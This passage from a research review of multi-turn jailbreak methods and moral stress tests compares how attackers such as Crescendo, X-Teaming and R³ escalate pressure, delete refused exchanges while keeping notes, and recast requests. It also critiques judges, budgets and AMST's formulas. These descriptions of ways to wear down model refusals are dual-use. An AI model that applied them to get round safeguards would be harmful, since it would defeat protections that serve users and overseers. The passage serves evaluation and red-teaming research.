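Between a fifth and a third of all attacks counted as successes only under the lenient standard, which allows incomplete answers. Attacks in run C cost about seven cents each.

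Shen and colleagues tested the phases by stopping the attacker early. The lenient success rate was 28.6% if the attack ended after the provoked refusal, 35.7% if it ended after the inconsistency, and 97.6% if it continued through the recast request. The recast request evidently matters, but a revealing reply to it triggers the final phase's checklist early, so the test cannot separate the effect of recasting the request from that of asking for the full answer. The median successful attack in run C took two turns, so at least half of the successful attacks cannot have gone through all five phases.

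The absolute rates are less reliable than the gap between the two standards. The test used only one goal per category of harm. In a pilot on 34 human-labeled replies, the jury wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. The jury's scores also guided the attacker, which could have learned to get high scores from the jury and not just to break the target. The team did not rerun any rival attack and does not claim a higher success rate than earlier methods.

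### Remembering a refusal that the target cannot see

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces R³, an attacker that keeps notes on refused exchanges after a program deletes them from the target's history. A judge gives each reply a risk score from 0 to 100, and the program deletes the exchange if the score isn't higher than the best so far. Another model updates a short summary of what the attacker tried, why it failed and which directions remain open. The attacker works from this summary instead of the transcript.

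The researchers tested R³ on six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and limited R³, Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack to 20 queries per run. Against GPT-4o, R³ succeeded at least once in five runs for 42.2% of 90 HarmBench requests, compared with 15.6% for the next-best method.

Removing one component at a time showed which ones mattered:

| Version of the attacker | Success within five runs |
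|---|---|
| Complete R³ | 51.1% |
| No summary, but the attacker learns why each attempt failed | 48.3% |
| Deletes failed attempts and forgets them | 36.1% |
| Never deletes failed attempts | 35.6% |

Deleting refusals barely helped unless the attacker kept a record of them. The summary added only about three points over a plain explanation of each failure, though it used slightly fewer tokens. The averages come from only two combinations, Llama 3 8B on 15 tasks and GPT-4o on the 90 requests, so small differences between versions mean little.

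The principle is also less new than Novikova and colleagues suggest. The 2024 Crescendo program already kept each refused question in the attacker's log, marked as refused but without a judge's explanation. They, however, describe Crescendo as dropping refused attempts from the attacker's memory as well as the target's. A version of Crescendo without that log would be a weaker baseline than the original.

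Their most useful finding for other tests is that increases in the judge's score, which many attackers treat as a sign that success is near, added little in these runs once the score had left the lowest band (0 to 20). Leaving that band made later success two to five times as likely on HarmBench. Conversations that reached 80 or more without succeeding went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked between 40 and 60. Part of the reason is R³'s own rule, since after a very high score almost no reply can beat the record and the attacker wastes its retries. Even so, the score is not proportional to how close the target is to failing.

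### How much of gradual pressure these attackers cover

The designs differ in ways that affect what a researcher can learn from their transcripts.

| Attacker | How it writes messages | Limit per conversation | After a refusal | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | From the latest reply | 10 rounds | Deletes the exchange and rewords | First success |
| GOAT | From a set of techniques and the replies | 5 turns | Leaves the refusal in the history | Turn limit |
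| Foot-in-the-Door | From a planned list | 12 levels, plus extra steps | Deletes the request and adds a smaller step or a correction | Last level |
| X-Teaming | From a plan and the replies | 7 turns (10 with the larger budget) | Rewrites the message if the score has fallen | First top score |
| SEMA | All in advance | 7 turns worked best | Sends the next planned message | Last message |
| AMT-X | From the current phase and the replies | 15 turns | Uses the refusal, or deletes a failed attempt | First success |
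| R³ | From a summary of earlier attempts | 20 queries | Deletes the exchange but keeps a note | First success |

The seven attackers cover escalation and adaptation well. Their retry counts overstate how well they cover persistence, because four of them can delete a failed exchange, so the target doesn't see the failed attempt when the attacker retries. When the target refuses an ordinary customer, the refusal stays in the conversation and, as Jordan found, can make later compliance more or less likely. Success rates measured with deletion may therefore be too high or too low for that customer.

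X-Teaming's successful attacks took about four turns and AMT-X's about two, so the effects of a long conversation have little time to accumulate. Few conversations reach turn 10, and those that do involve the hardest goals and the most resistant targets. This makes them a poor sample for studying whether long conversations weaken a model.

Stopping at the first success also hides what would happen next. In the refund run, the program ended the conversation when the assistant broke the rule at turn 4, so the transcript cannot show whether the assistant would have noticed the mistake, refused a second improper refund or granted that too. GOAT continues to its turn limit and could provide some evidence of this, but its success rate is the same whether or not the target recovers. SEMA counts only the final reply. If a target gave an unsafe answer at turn 3 and refused at turn 5, the final turn,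 GOAT would record a successful attack and SEMA a failed one.

These attacks almost never use mild pressure. The standard goals are seriously harmful requests, and the attackers search for whatever works best. A successful transcript shows that the pressure was sufficient but not how much of it was necessary. Crescendo's swear-word experiment comes closer to showing how much was necessary, because the researchers removed one turn at a time and measured the effect. To learn whether a polite reminder would have influenced the shop's assistant as much as an invented late parcel, researchers would have to run both versions.

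## What remains when budgets and judges are held equal

The success rates in the previous section cannot be used to rank the attacks, because each team chose its own turn limit, number of retries and judge. Zhang and colleagues reran five attacks under the same conditions to see how much their success rates would still differ. Their benchmark, MT-JailBench, includes Crescendo, Foot-in-the-Door, X-Teaming, ActorBreaker (a newer name for ActorAttack) and Chain of Attack, which plans messages that move closer in meaning to the forbidden goal.

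All five attacks targeted the same 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the messages for every attack.

### Five attacks under the same conditions

The team measured the budget in interactions. An interaction was one message to the target and its reply, and retries counted toward the total. In the abundant setting, each attack kept roughly its published configuration and could use up to 50 interactions. X-Teaming, for example, could try ten strategies. In the limited setting, each attack had at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, and none could restart with a new plan.

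Each attack also came with a judge. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door have their own yes-or-no judges, while the other three attacks share a judge that scores replies from 1 to 5. The team counted successes once by the attack's own judge and once by a stricter rule under which all three judges had to agree. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Attack | 50 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, all three judges | 10 interactions, all three judges |
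|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The smaller budget hurt the attacks that rely on backtracking or restarting with a new plan. Chain of Attack lost 35 points and X-Teaming lost 25, while Crescendo stayed near 24%. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo's rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. A smaller budget should not help an attacker, so that rise probably shows how far these figures can move by chance.

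The choice of judge mattered even more for Foot-in-the-Door, whose success rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when all three judges had to agree. The judges' instructions set different standards for success. In one example given to Chain of Attack's judge, a reply that refuses the request but then offers something on the topic counts as a success, whereas the five-point judge gives its top score only to replies that completely fulfil the request. The two yes-or-no judges generally gave similar rates, but on Foot-in-the-Door's conversations, Chain of Attack's judge counted less than half as many successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge written for one attack can inflate that attack's results.

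Requiring all three judges to agree is a strict standard, but the judges are not independent. All three are GPT-4o with different prompts, so they may make the same mistakes. An attack that stops once its own lenient judge marks it as successful also has no further turns in which to meet the stricter judges' criteria. Foot-in-the-Door might therefore score above 12.0% if a stricter judge guided it.

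With both controls in place, the ranking of attacks on GPT-5 changes almost completely. Crescendo moves from last to second, behind X-Teaming, and Foot-in-the-Door drops from second to last. Crescendo comes first on the other three targets, with 67.3% on GPT-4o, 63.5% on Llama 3 70B and 45.9% on Llama 3 8B, and X-Teaming comes second on each. The gap between the best and worst attack on GPT-5 shrinks from 57 points to about 18. Some of the remaining differences are tiny, such as Chain of Attack's lead over ActorBreaker of one behaviour out of 159.

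Both settings capped conversations at five turns, fewer than Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door originally allowed. The ranking may not hold in longer conversations, where pressure has more turns to build.

### Which part of an attack does the work

Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with their counterparts from other attacks, using GPT-4o as the target and allowing 20 interactions. Success fell substantially when they replaced the component that writes the messages. Changing how the attack rewrites a failed message, or how it decides whether to retry or move on, had a more moderate effect. Message generation explained most of the variation, at least for this target and with Crescendo as the starting point. The team also had to simplify some components to make them interchangeable, so Chain of Attack, for instance, could no longer go back to an earlier turn.

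Crescendo and X-Teaming, the strongest attacks under both controls, are also the only two of the five that write each message after reading the conversation so far. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the two attacks' success. However, an attack can also succeed without adapting to the conversation, as SEMA does.

Another experiment compared two ways of varying attacks between runs. X-Teaming's generator followed a different written strategy in each run, while Crescendo's kept the same instructions and relied on randomness in the model's output. Over 15 runs, Crescendo's success rate rose faster at first, but the two ended at a similar level. Some of X-Teaming's earlier gain from using more plans per goal may therefore have come from the extra attempts rather than the plans' content.

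An attack that combined Crescendo's message generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control beat both originals on 19 of 21 target models.

### Whether the separate turns matter

Every attack in that benchmark takes place over multiple turns, so the results cannot show whether one long message would have worked as well. Several studies compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks directly, but a fair comparison has to allow the same number of attempts for each.

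Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, reported a success rate of 86% against Llama 3.1 8B with up to five turns and 35% with one. After a failure, their attacker reads the reply and tries a new message in the same conversation, so five turns also mean up to five attempts. The formula from the first section shows how much that could explain. If a single message has a 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent messages succeeds is

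1 − 0.65^5

or about 88%, slightly more than the attack achieved in conversation. The figure would be lower if the failures were concentrated on certain goals, as with target B in the first section, and the conversation would then deserve more of the credit. Reddy and colleagues suggest that long exchanges wear down a model's defences, but they had no group of five single-message attempts to test this against.

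*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations, each two to six turns long, with single messages written for the same harmful goals, allowing one trial for each. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised success by as much as 44.8 points.

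The conversations and the single messages got the same number of attempts in the test, but the conversations had an advantage because the team had already tried them on several models and kept those that worked. The team describes no such selection for the single messages. A different program wrote the single messages, so the quality of the writing may also have differed.

A smaller test by Song and colleagues avoids the selection problem. Their trained generators turned each of 50 new harmful requests into conversations. Compared with the plain request, conversations of two to six turns raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points on a small DeepSeek model, 6.8 on Qwen3 8B and 12.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. Extending the conversations to seven to ten turns lowered success on Llama from 20.8% to 14.8% and changed it by no more than two points on the other two models. The modest gains over plain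 requests combine the effect of extra turns with the effect of persuasion, because the plain requests made no attempt to persuade.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, turned conversations into single messages. They took the 537 successful conversations that Li, Han and colleagues published in 2024, removed any replies, and arranged the user's messages in one of three fixed layouts, such as a numbered list. A reply counted as a success if a model judge scored it at least 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

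| Target | Original conversation | Single message, range over three layouts | Best of the three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

The widely quoted gain of 17.5 points, on GPT-4o, comes from the last column, which counts the most harmful of three replies, one for each layout. The single message therefore gets three attempts and the conversation gets one. When each layout is tested separately, both get one attempt, and the single message succeeds more often than the conversation in six of the 12 comparisons and less often in the other six. When only replies with the maximum harmfulness score count as successes, it succeeds less often in ten of the 12. Putting a conversation into one message often kept the attack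 working but usually produced fewer of the most harmful answers.

The comparison is also somewhat biased against the multi-turn conversations, because the human testers had written their follow-ups for a different model, and because the single messages drew on what the testers had learned to ask in the original conversations.

That last point separates two possible uses of a conversation. It may help the attacker discover the right messages, or the target may need to have gone through the earlier turns before it complies. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested the second possibility by removing messages from the start of finished attacks. They sent the remaining messages unchanged in a new conversation and let the target write new replies. If v is the original attack's score, v_k the score when only the last k messages remain, and ε a small permitted drop,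 the "effective horizon" is

H = min { k : v_k ≥ v − ε }

In the refund run from the previous section, the attacker's last message reported a late parcel and asked for the waiver. If that message alone were enough to get the refund in a new chat, H would be 1 out of 4.

In attacks of three or more turns, about half the messages were enough, on average, for the attack to work. For 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the average was 51%, or between two and three messages. The method probably overstates how many messages can be removed, because it picks the shortest sequence that works and a target's replies vary from run to run. Still, many attacks needed more than their last message, which suggests that some earlier turns influenced the target. Wei and colleagues also note that the attacker may have needed the removed turns to find the later ones.

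In *David vs. Goliath*, a 2026 study of one AI agent attacking another, researchers trained an attacker either to send a single message with a larger text allowance or to use up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, peak success during training was 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with up to three. The attacker settled on short, direct messages in both cases, so extra turns may have been of little use. By contrast, in *SoK*, a 2026 review with its own experiments, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found that success depended more on how an attacker organised a harmful goal across turns than on matched increases in context length or number of queries. This suggests that extra attempts do not fully explain the success of escalating conversations.

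### A control that would isolate the turns

A cleaner experiment would use the same attacker, goals, judge and number of messages in every condition, and change only what each side can remember:

| Condition | What the attacker remembers | What the target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| One chat with five turns | Every earlier message and reply | Every earlier message and reply |
| Five new chats, with notes | Every earlier message and reply | Nothing |
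| Five new chats, without notes | Nothing | Nothing |

In the shop, the customer would either stay in one chat or open a new one for each message, with or without notes on what the assistant had said. If notes improve the results across new chats, the attacker is learning from the replies. If staying in one chat improves them further, the conversation itself is affecting the target. The single messages would need the same text allowance as the whole conversation, and a success in any of the five replies would have to count in every condition.

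*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses part of this design. It limits multi-turn attacks to one attempt of at most five turns and gives single-turn attackers roughly as many calls to the target. One of the single-turn attackers, PAIR, can rewrite its message up to five times based on the target's replies, but the target sees none of the earlier exchanges. PAIR and the multi-turn attacks are different methods, though, so a gap between their results could still come from better-written messages.

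The experiment would also need repeated runs. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an early comparison of the two formats, ran each prompt once and notes in its limitations section that chance could have affected the size of the gap.

### When people check the flagged failures

Even with equal budgets, a comparison is unreliable if the judge misclassifies replies. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, October 2026) started with 97 harmful requests, more than 95% of which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused. A program reworded these into 1,836 variants, for example by paraphrasing them or changing the group of people they mentioned. Three classifier models then voted on whether each reply refused or complied, and people reviewed every failure they flagged.

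The vote flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with a variant. Three researchers then checked whether the variant was still harmful in the same way and whether the reply really complied. Only 19 cases, or 6.1%, passed both checks.

Most of the other 293 were not simple errors by the judges. In 159 cases the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so a helpful answer was not the failure the test was meant to detect. The reviewers could not agree about the intent in another 18. Of the 135 replies to rewordings that kept the harmful intent, 94 did not comply, 19 did, and 22 were unclear or divided the reviewers.

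The faulty variants were also concentrated among the flagged cases. In a separate sample of 150 variants, 89% had kept their harmful intent, compared with 28% of the variants that led to the 312 flags. A model is more likely to answer a request that has become harmless, so a search for compliance tends to select faulty variants.

The 6.1% figure does not carry over to other judges, partly because it depends on how common real failures are. For example, a judge might catch every real failure but also wrongly flag 5% of acceptable replies. Among 1,000 replies with 500 real failures, it would flag 525, and 95% of those flags would be correct. With only ten real failures, it would flag about 60, and only one in six would be correct. Moshood and colleagues used single messages to test models that rarely failed, whereas many of the multi-turn attacks described earlier succeed more than half the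 time. The judges in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark compare each reply with the original goal, which should prevent a harmless change of subject from counting as a success.

The result shows that a count of flagged failures can be badly wrong when failures are rare, even if three classifiers vote. This problem matters more as models improve, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the flags. The 19 confirmed cases were still important because they contradicted six of the nine safety claims that the team could test this way from the developers' documents.

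Judges can also miss successful attacks. For the small DeepSeek model in Song and colleagues' main test, the measured success rate was 83.3% with Llama Guard as the judge and 26.6% with GPT-4o mini. When people labelled a sample of the replies, their labels matched Llama Guard's 77% of the time and GPT-4o mini's only 13% of the time. All of GPT-4o mini's errors in that sample were successful attacks it had missed. Moshood and colleagues reviewed only flagged replies, so their check could not have found such errors.

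## Adversarial Moral Stress Testing: a structured framework

Jamshidi and colleagues designed Adversarial Moral Stress Testing (AMST), published in April 2026, to measure how much a model's replies to an ordinary ethical question change as the pressure around the question grows from turn to turn. A program records the change whether or not any reply breaks a rule, whereas the attacks in the last two sections all aim for a success that a judge can count.

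AMST builds on *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (Jamshidi, Wazed Nafi and colleagues, 2025), which tested models without pressure. The researchers put 500 generated ethical questions to GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek model and scored the replies automatically. The averages were 0.79 and 0.81 out of 1, and fewer than 5% of either model's replies counted as unsafe. The researchers concluded that the models' moral behaviour was stable over time, citing as evidence that a reply's score was unrelated to how long the model took to produce it. But response time doesn't show whether a model will answer the same way later. The team designed AMST to test how models behave when the questions put them under pressure.

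### How the pressure builds

A test runs as follows:

1. The researchers choose a question that contains no deliberate pressure. In their example, a colleague wants advice on settling a workplace dispute fairly.
2. A program draws two of five stressors, which are time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception and conflict of interest.
3. A separate language model rewrites the question to add one stressor, then rewrites the result to add the other, with instructions to keep the underlying task the same. The user in the example now has five minutes to decide, is a close friend of the colleague, and has a manager who expects support.
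4. A rule checks that the new text contains words typical of each stressor, such as "urgent" for time pressure. If it doesn't, the program discards the text and generates another. People inspect a small sample.
5. The target replies, and the program scores the reply.
6. The program draws a new stressor, combines it with the target's last reply to form the next message, and repeats the process for a set number of turns.

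The rewriting model runs at its least random setting, so the same instruction should always produce the same text. This helps other teams repeat the test, but it is unclear how regenerating a rejected question would produce a different one.

Jamshidi and colleagues describe the last step in three incompatible ways. One formula adds the reply and the new stressor to the conversation so far. The published algorithm joins only the latest reply and the new stressor, so the original dilemma disappears unless the reply repeats it. Another formula rewrites the previous question and leaves out the reply. Only the first version resembles an ordinary chat, in which context accumulates.

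The team contrasts AMST with red-teaming but presents it as a complement to existing benchmarks, whose prompts could serve as the starting questions. This approach would not work for every benchmark. HarmBench, for example, contains only harmful requests, so it cannot supply benign questions.

To show what AMST adds, Jamshidi and colleagues compare its features with those of HarmBench, JailbreakBench and two broader benchmarks, HELM and DecodingTrust, none of which follows a model's behaviour over several turns. They acknowledge that they compare methods, not results. The comparison also omits multi-turn attackers such as Crescendo and X-Teaming.

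### The formulas

The program gives each reply several scores. A classifier measures toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive language. Semantic risk counts how many of 24 patterns of unsafe advice the reply matches, such as encouragement of an illegal act. The refusal score is the share of phrases on a list, such as "I cannot assist with that request", that appear in the reply. Two formulas combine these scores:

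deviation = 0.7 × semantic risk + 0.3 × toxicity

robustness index = max(0, 1 − deviation + refusal)

Semantic risk has the larger weight because polite advice can do more damage than rude language. The index falls when a reply matches the patterns of harm and rises when the model refuses.

Drift measures how much the scores change between turns. If m(y_t) is the list of scores for the reply at turn t, then

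drift_t = ‖m(y_(t+1)) − m(y_t)‖

The program calculates each distance by squaring the change in each score, adding the squares and taking the square root. It then adds up the distances to get the total drift for the conversation.

A last formula lowers a model's overall score if its replies are inconsistent:

R = mean(m) − 0.5 × variance(m)

Here m is a single number for each reply. Suppose two models both average 0.8 on a scale where higher is better. One scores 0.8 every time, while the other alternates between 0.6 and 1.0, which gives a variance of 0.04. The steady model gets an R of 0.80 and the erratic one 0.78.

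However, Jamshidi and colleagues define m as the combined risk of a reply, so higher is worse. Under the formula as written, a consistently harmful model scores as more robust than a consistently harmless one. The sum also includes refusal and reasoning, which count in a model's favour elsewhere in the paper. The formula would make sense if m were a robustness score, and the team may have calculated it that way.

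### Checking the worked example

Jamshidi and colleagues illustrate the scores with a reply to the workplace question. Its toxicity is 0.02, its semantic risk 0.10 and its refusal score 0.32. They list a deviation of 0.09 and a robustness index of 0.91, but neither value follows from the formulas:

deviation = 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.076

robustness index = 1 − 0.09 + 0.32 = 1.23

The second calculation uses the listed deviation of 0.09. With the corrected 0.076, the index would be 1.244.

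The printed 0.91 equals 1 − 0.09, so the refusal score seems to be missing from the calculation. The team calls the index bounded, but the formula allows values up to 2, and the results group scores in bands that end at 1. The semantic risk of 0.10 is also puzzling, because a count of matched patterns should be a whole number. The team later mentions rescaling every score to between 0 and 1 but does not explain how.

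These numbers are only an illustration, so the errors do not prove that the experiments used faulty code. But because of the errors, readers cannot tell whether the reported robustness scores include refusals.

### What the experiments found

Jamshidi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, all first released in 2024. They report that robustness fell as stress increased, fastest in DeepSeek V3 and slowest in Llama 3 8B. Drift accumulated over successive turns, and the models ranked in the same order.

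The paper omits most of the evidence for these claims. Its tables on the decline and on drift rank the models but show symbols such as μ_L instead of averages and slopes. It also gives the number of questions, variants and turns only as N, k and T. Without these figures, readers can't judge how large the decline was or how much of it could be chance.

Even the direction of "robustness loss" is uncertain. The team defines it as current robustness minus initial robustness, so a decline gives a negative value. Yet they interpret negative values at low stress as a sign of stability and higher values as a decline.

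The growth in drift may also mean less than it appears to, because distances cannot be negative and so their running total never falls. A model that alternated between the same two replies would accumulate drift at a constant rate without getting any worse. Elsewhere, the team defines drift as the change in the deviation score. That score can fall as well as rise, so a rising total would be informative under this definition. They do not make clear which definition they used for the graph.

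The program measures reasoning by counting four expressions in each reply ("because", "therefore", "as a result" and "this implies"). Replies with more than one of them had higher robustness scores, and the difference was statistically significant for every model, though the table for this result also contains symbols where the values should be. The researchers warn that the count is only a rough sign of explicit justification, but they conclude that deliberate reasoning appears to play a central role in robust moral behaviour. The difference could also come from length, since longer replies tend to contain more of these expressions.

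#### The cliff between 0.4 and 0.7

Jamshidi and colleagues also report a "robustness cliff". They grouped the cases by their robustness score before stress. Cases that began at 0.4 or below scored poorly afterwards, those above 0.7 remained stable, and those in between had mixed results. They compare this to a phase transition, in which a model copes with moderate pressure and then deteriorates rapidly.

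The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 are starting scores, not amounts of stress, so they don't measure how much pressure a model withstands before it fails. The grouping would also produce a similar pattern if stress had no effect, because low-scoring cases would stay low and high-scoring cases would stay high. A threshold effect requires robustness to fall further in the low group than its starting scores predict. The team says that a statistical model with separate slopes for the three groups fitted the data better than a single straight line, which would support such an effect, but publishes neither the slopes nor the measure of fit.

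#### The order of the stressors

One of the paper's research questions is whether the order of the stressors matters. Adding a deadline and then a conflict of interest can produce a different prompt from adding them in reverse, and the team says it tested different orders. However, no result compares the models' replies to the same stressors in two different orders. One of the two analyses under this question concerns increasingly forceful instructions, which are not among the five stressors, and the other compares the three models' average robustness after stress. Jamshidi and colleagues still conclude that order affects ethical outcomes, but they have shown only that it can change the prompt.

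#### Conflicting averages

Some tables do contain numbers, but they disagree about which model is most robust.

| Model | Average deviation | Average robustness under adversarial conditions | Average robustness after stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o ranks last in one robustness column and first in the other, and the paper does not explain the difference. The text is also inconsistent about which model has the lowest average deviation. It is GPT-4o in one passage and Llama 3 8B in another.

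Rearranging the index formula gives the average refusal score as robustness plus deviation minus 1, which allows the columns to be checked against each other. With the robustness figures under adversarial conditions, the score is 0.00 for Llama 3 8B, 0.01 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for DeepSeek V3, which is possible if the models rarely refused. With the figures after stress, Llama 3 8B's score would be −0.08, which is impossible because the score is a share of phrases. The two robustness columns therefore cannot both describe the replies behind the deviation figures, unless the team used a different formula.

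The team infers from the averages after stress that robustness rises sharply once a model is capable enough. Three models are too few to locate a threshold, and the paper includes no measure of capability. The 95% confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they extend only one standard error on either side of the average. Intervals of the correct width still would not overlap, so the differences between the models' averages after stress are unlikely to be due to chance.

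The original data could resolve much of this. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a replication package with every prompt and the full list of refusal phrases, but they give no link to it. There appears to be no public copy of the package and no later version of the paper. Polytechnique Montréal's July 6 list of the lead researcher's publications, *Documents publiés en 2026* (2026), includes the earlier pipeline, presented at a workshop in April, but not AMST.

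### Whether the scores capture moral failure

Complete tables would not solve every problem, because some of the faults lie in the scoring.

Drift measures the size of a change in the scores but not its direction, so a model that becomes more cautious can drift as much as one that becomes more harmful. Suppose a reply's semantic risk rises by 0.3 because the model has started to recommend something harmful. The deviation and the robustness index, which are also in the list of scores, each change by 0.21, so drift is √(0.3² + 0.21² + 0.21²), or 0.42. If the refusal score rises by 0.3 instead, because the model has become more cautious, the index also rises by 0.3, and drift is √(0.3² + 0.3²), which is again 0.42.

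Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour does not always get worse and that models sometimes recover, so they examine robustness and drift together throughout the conversation. That could separate the two cases above, since the index falls in one and rises in the other. But this only works if a rise in the index means that behaviour has improved, and for benign questions it often doesn't.

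A reply that gives sound advice on the workplace dispute, with no refusal phrases and no harmful content, scores 1. A reply that declines to discuss the dispute and uses a third of the listed phrases scores 1.33, so the less helpful reply gets the better score. The team responds that a model that refused everything would stand out in its score distribution and drift, but its high scores, with almost no variation or drift, would fit the framework's description of a robust model. The index is better suited to requests that a model ought to refuse. To use it with benign questions, researchers would need to count an unnecessary refusal as a failure, as TACT-Bench does by pairing each attack with a legitimate request.

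Another problem with the refusal score is that long-winded refusals score higher than plain ones, because the score is the share of listed stock phrases that a reply contains. A typical refusal contains only one or two. If the list had 20 phrases, "I cannot assist with that request" would score 0.05, and only an absurd reply containing all 20 would score 1.

#### Phrase matching compared with human labels

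How well a list of phrases detects refusals depends on how the models word their replies. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier. Phrase matching did much worse in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), which tested it on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies that a standard list of 31 phrases flagged, 93.0% were real refusals, but the list missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

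*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used a simple rule, phrase matching, to measure unnecessary refusals because other teams can reproduce the result exactly, which is not always possible with a commercial model as judge. It also found that phrase matching worked less well on a model without instruction training, whose refusals did not follow the usual wording. Replies to moral dilemmas are likely to cause similar trouble. Phrase matching may count "I can't tell you whose side to take, but here is how to hear both" as a refusal although it is helpful advice, and may miss a reply that quietly changes the subject.

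A model judge can make finer distinctions, such as between explicit and implicit non-compliance. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge that did this matched the human label for the model's basic response on 95 of 100 replies.

The patterns for harmful advice are probably a greater weakness, because moral failures have no standard wording. If the target tells the user to side with the friend and keep the friendship secret, the advice is unfair but may match none of the patterns. Other stress tests have the same difficulty. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) lists "you have" among the signs that a health assistant has made a forbidden diagnosis, a rule that would also catch "you have the right to a second opinion".

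Jamshidi and colleagues recognise that automated rules may miss what people would notice, and they say they checked both the refusal phrases and the harm patterns against human labels. They promise to report the error rates and a test of whether the 0.7 weighting matters, but the published results contain neither. They advise readers to treat the scores as comparisons between models, not as absolute measures. That is sensible in principle, but the conflicting averages cast doubt on those comparisons.

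### Whether the pressure is under control

AMST adds a stressor at every turn, so stress increases with the number of turns. By the fourth turn, the target has faced five stressors (some possibly repeated), a longer text and several of its own replies, any of which could make its advice worse. Because the method feeds those replies back into the conversation, turns differ in more than the added stress. Jamshidi and colleagues argue that the added stress is the only difference between turns and must therefore explain the change. They ran questions without stress as a baseline but do not report continuing those conversations for the same number of turns.

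Later researchers have used stronger controls. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), a partner, a colleague or a client challenges a model's accounting estimate. The control message asks the model to confirm or revise its estimate but expresses no disagreement, which shows whether a further turn alone changes the answer. When the researchers add an incentive, they compare it with a neutral sentence of about the same length. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) pairs scenarios with versions in which mundane details replace the pressure. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares three levels of pressure with an unpressured version of the same 180 cases.

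AMST has no comparable scale. Jamshidi and colleagues describe increasing stress intensity, but they treat each stressor as either present or absent, so a five-minute deadline counts the same as a five-day one. They also weight all stressors equally, although emotional distress may affect a model far more than moral uncertainty does.

The target models may not face the same pressure. The published algorithm draws the later stressors separately for each model, so GPT-4o might encounter deception at the second turn while DeepSeek V3 encounters a deadline. These differences would average out over enough conversations, but the number of conversations is unknown. The team says that every model received identical prompts, but this cannot be literally true after the first turn if each message includes the target's own reply.

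AMST chooses stressors without regard to the target's replies, so, like any fixed schedule, it cannot follow up on a weakness that appears in a reply. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive adversary might produce different results. AMST covers persistence, because the user keeps seeking advice, and accumulation, if the conversation stays in the target's context. It does not cover adaptation, and it does not cover escalation in the strict sense because the pressure grows but the request does not.

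### Applying the idea to the shop's assistant

AMST's central idea is to add named pressures to an otherwise unchanged question. This idea does not depend on the published results, and a researcher could apply it to the shop's assistant while avoiding most of the faults above.

The test would use two versions of the refund request. In one, the kettle arrived 45 days ago and the assistant must refuse. In the other, it arrived 20 days ago and the assistant must issue the refund. Every conversation would last four turns and contain between zero and three stressors, with neutral sentences of similar length replacing any that are left out. The researcher could then vary the pressure without changing the conversation's length, and vary the length in a separate test with the pressure held constant. Each model would receive the same customer messages, and the shop's records would show whether it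 had issued a refund.

This design could also test the claim about order. Five stressors make ten pairs, and each pair has two orders, giving 20 versions of a conversation. With 100 customer stories, that is 2,000 conversations for each model. Suppose the stories and the wording of each stressor stayed the same, but the assistant wrongly paid in 9% of conversations when a deadline came before an emotional appeal and in 3% when it came after. That would be evidence of an order effect, and the researcher could repeat the test on the next model to see whether it persists.

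## Other stress tests: graded pressure and simulated users

AMST's results cannot show how much more an adaptive opponent would find. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Slow Drift of Support* by running the same 50 simulated patients against the same three models, once on a fixed schedule and once with a planner that reacted to each reply.

### Fixed and adaptive pressure on the same models

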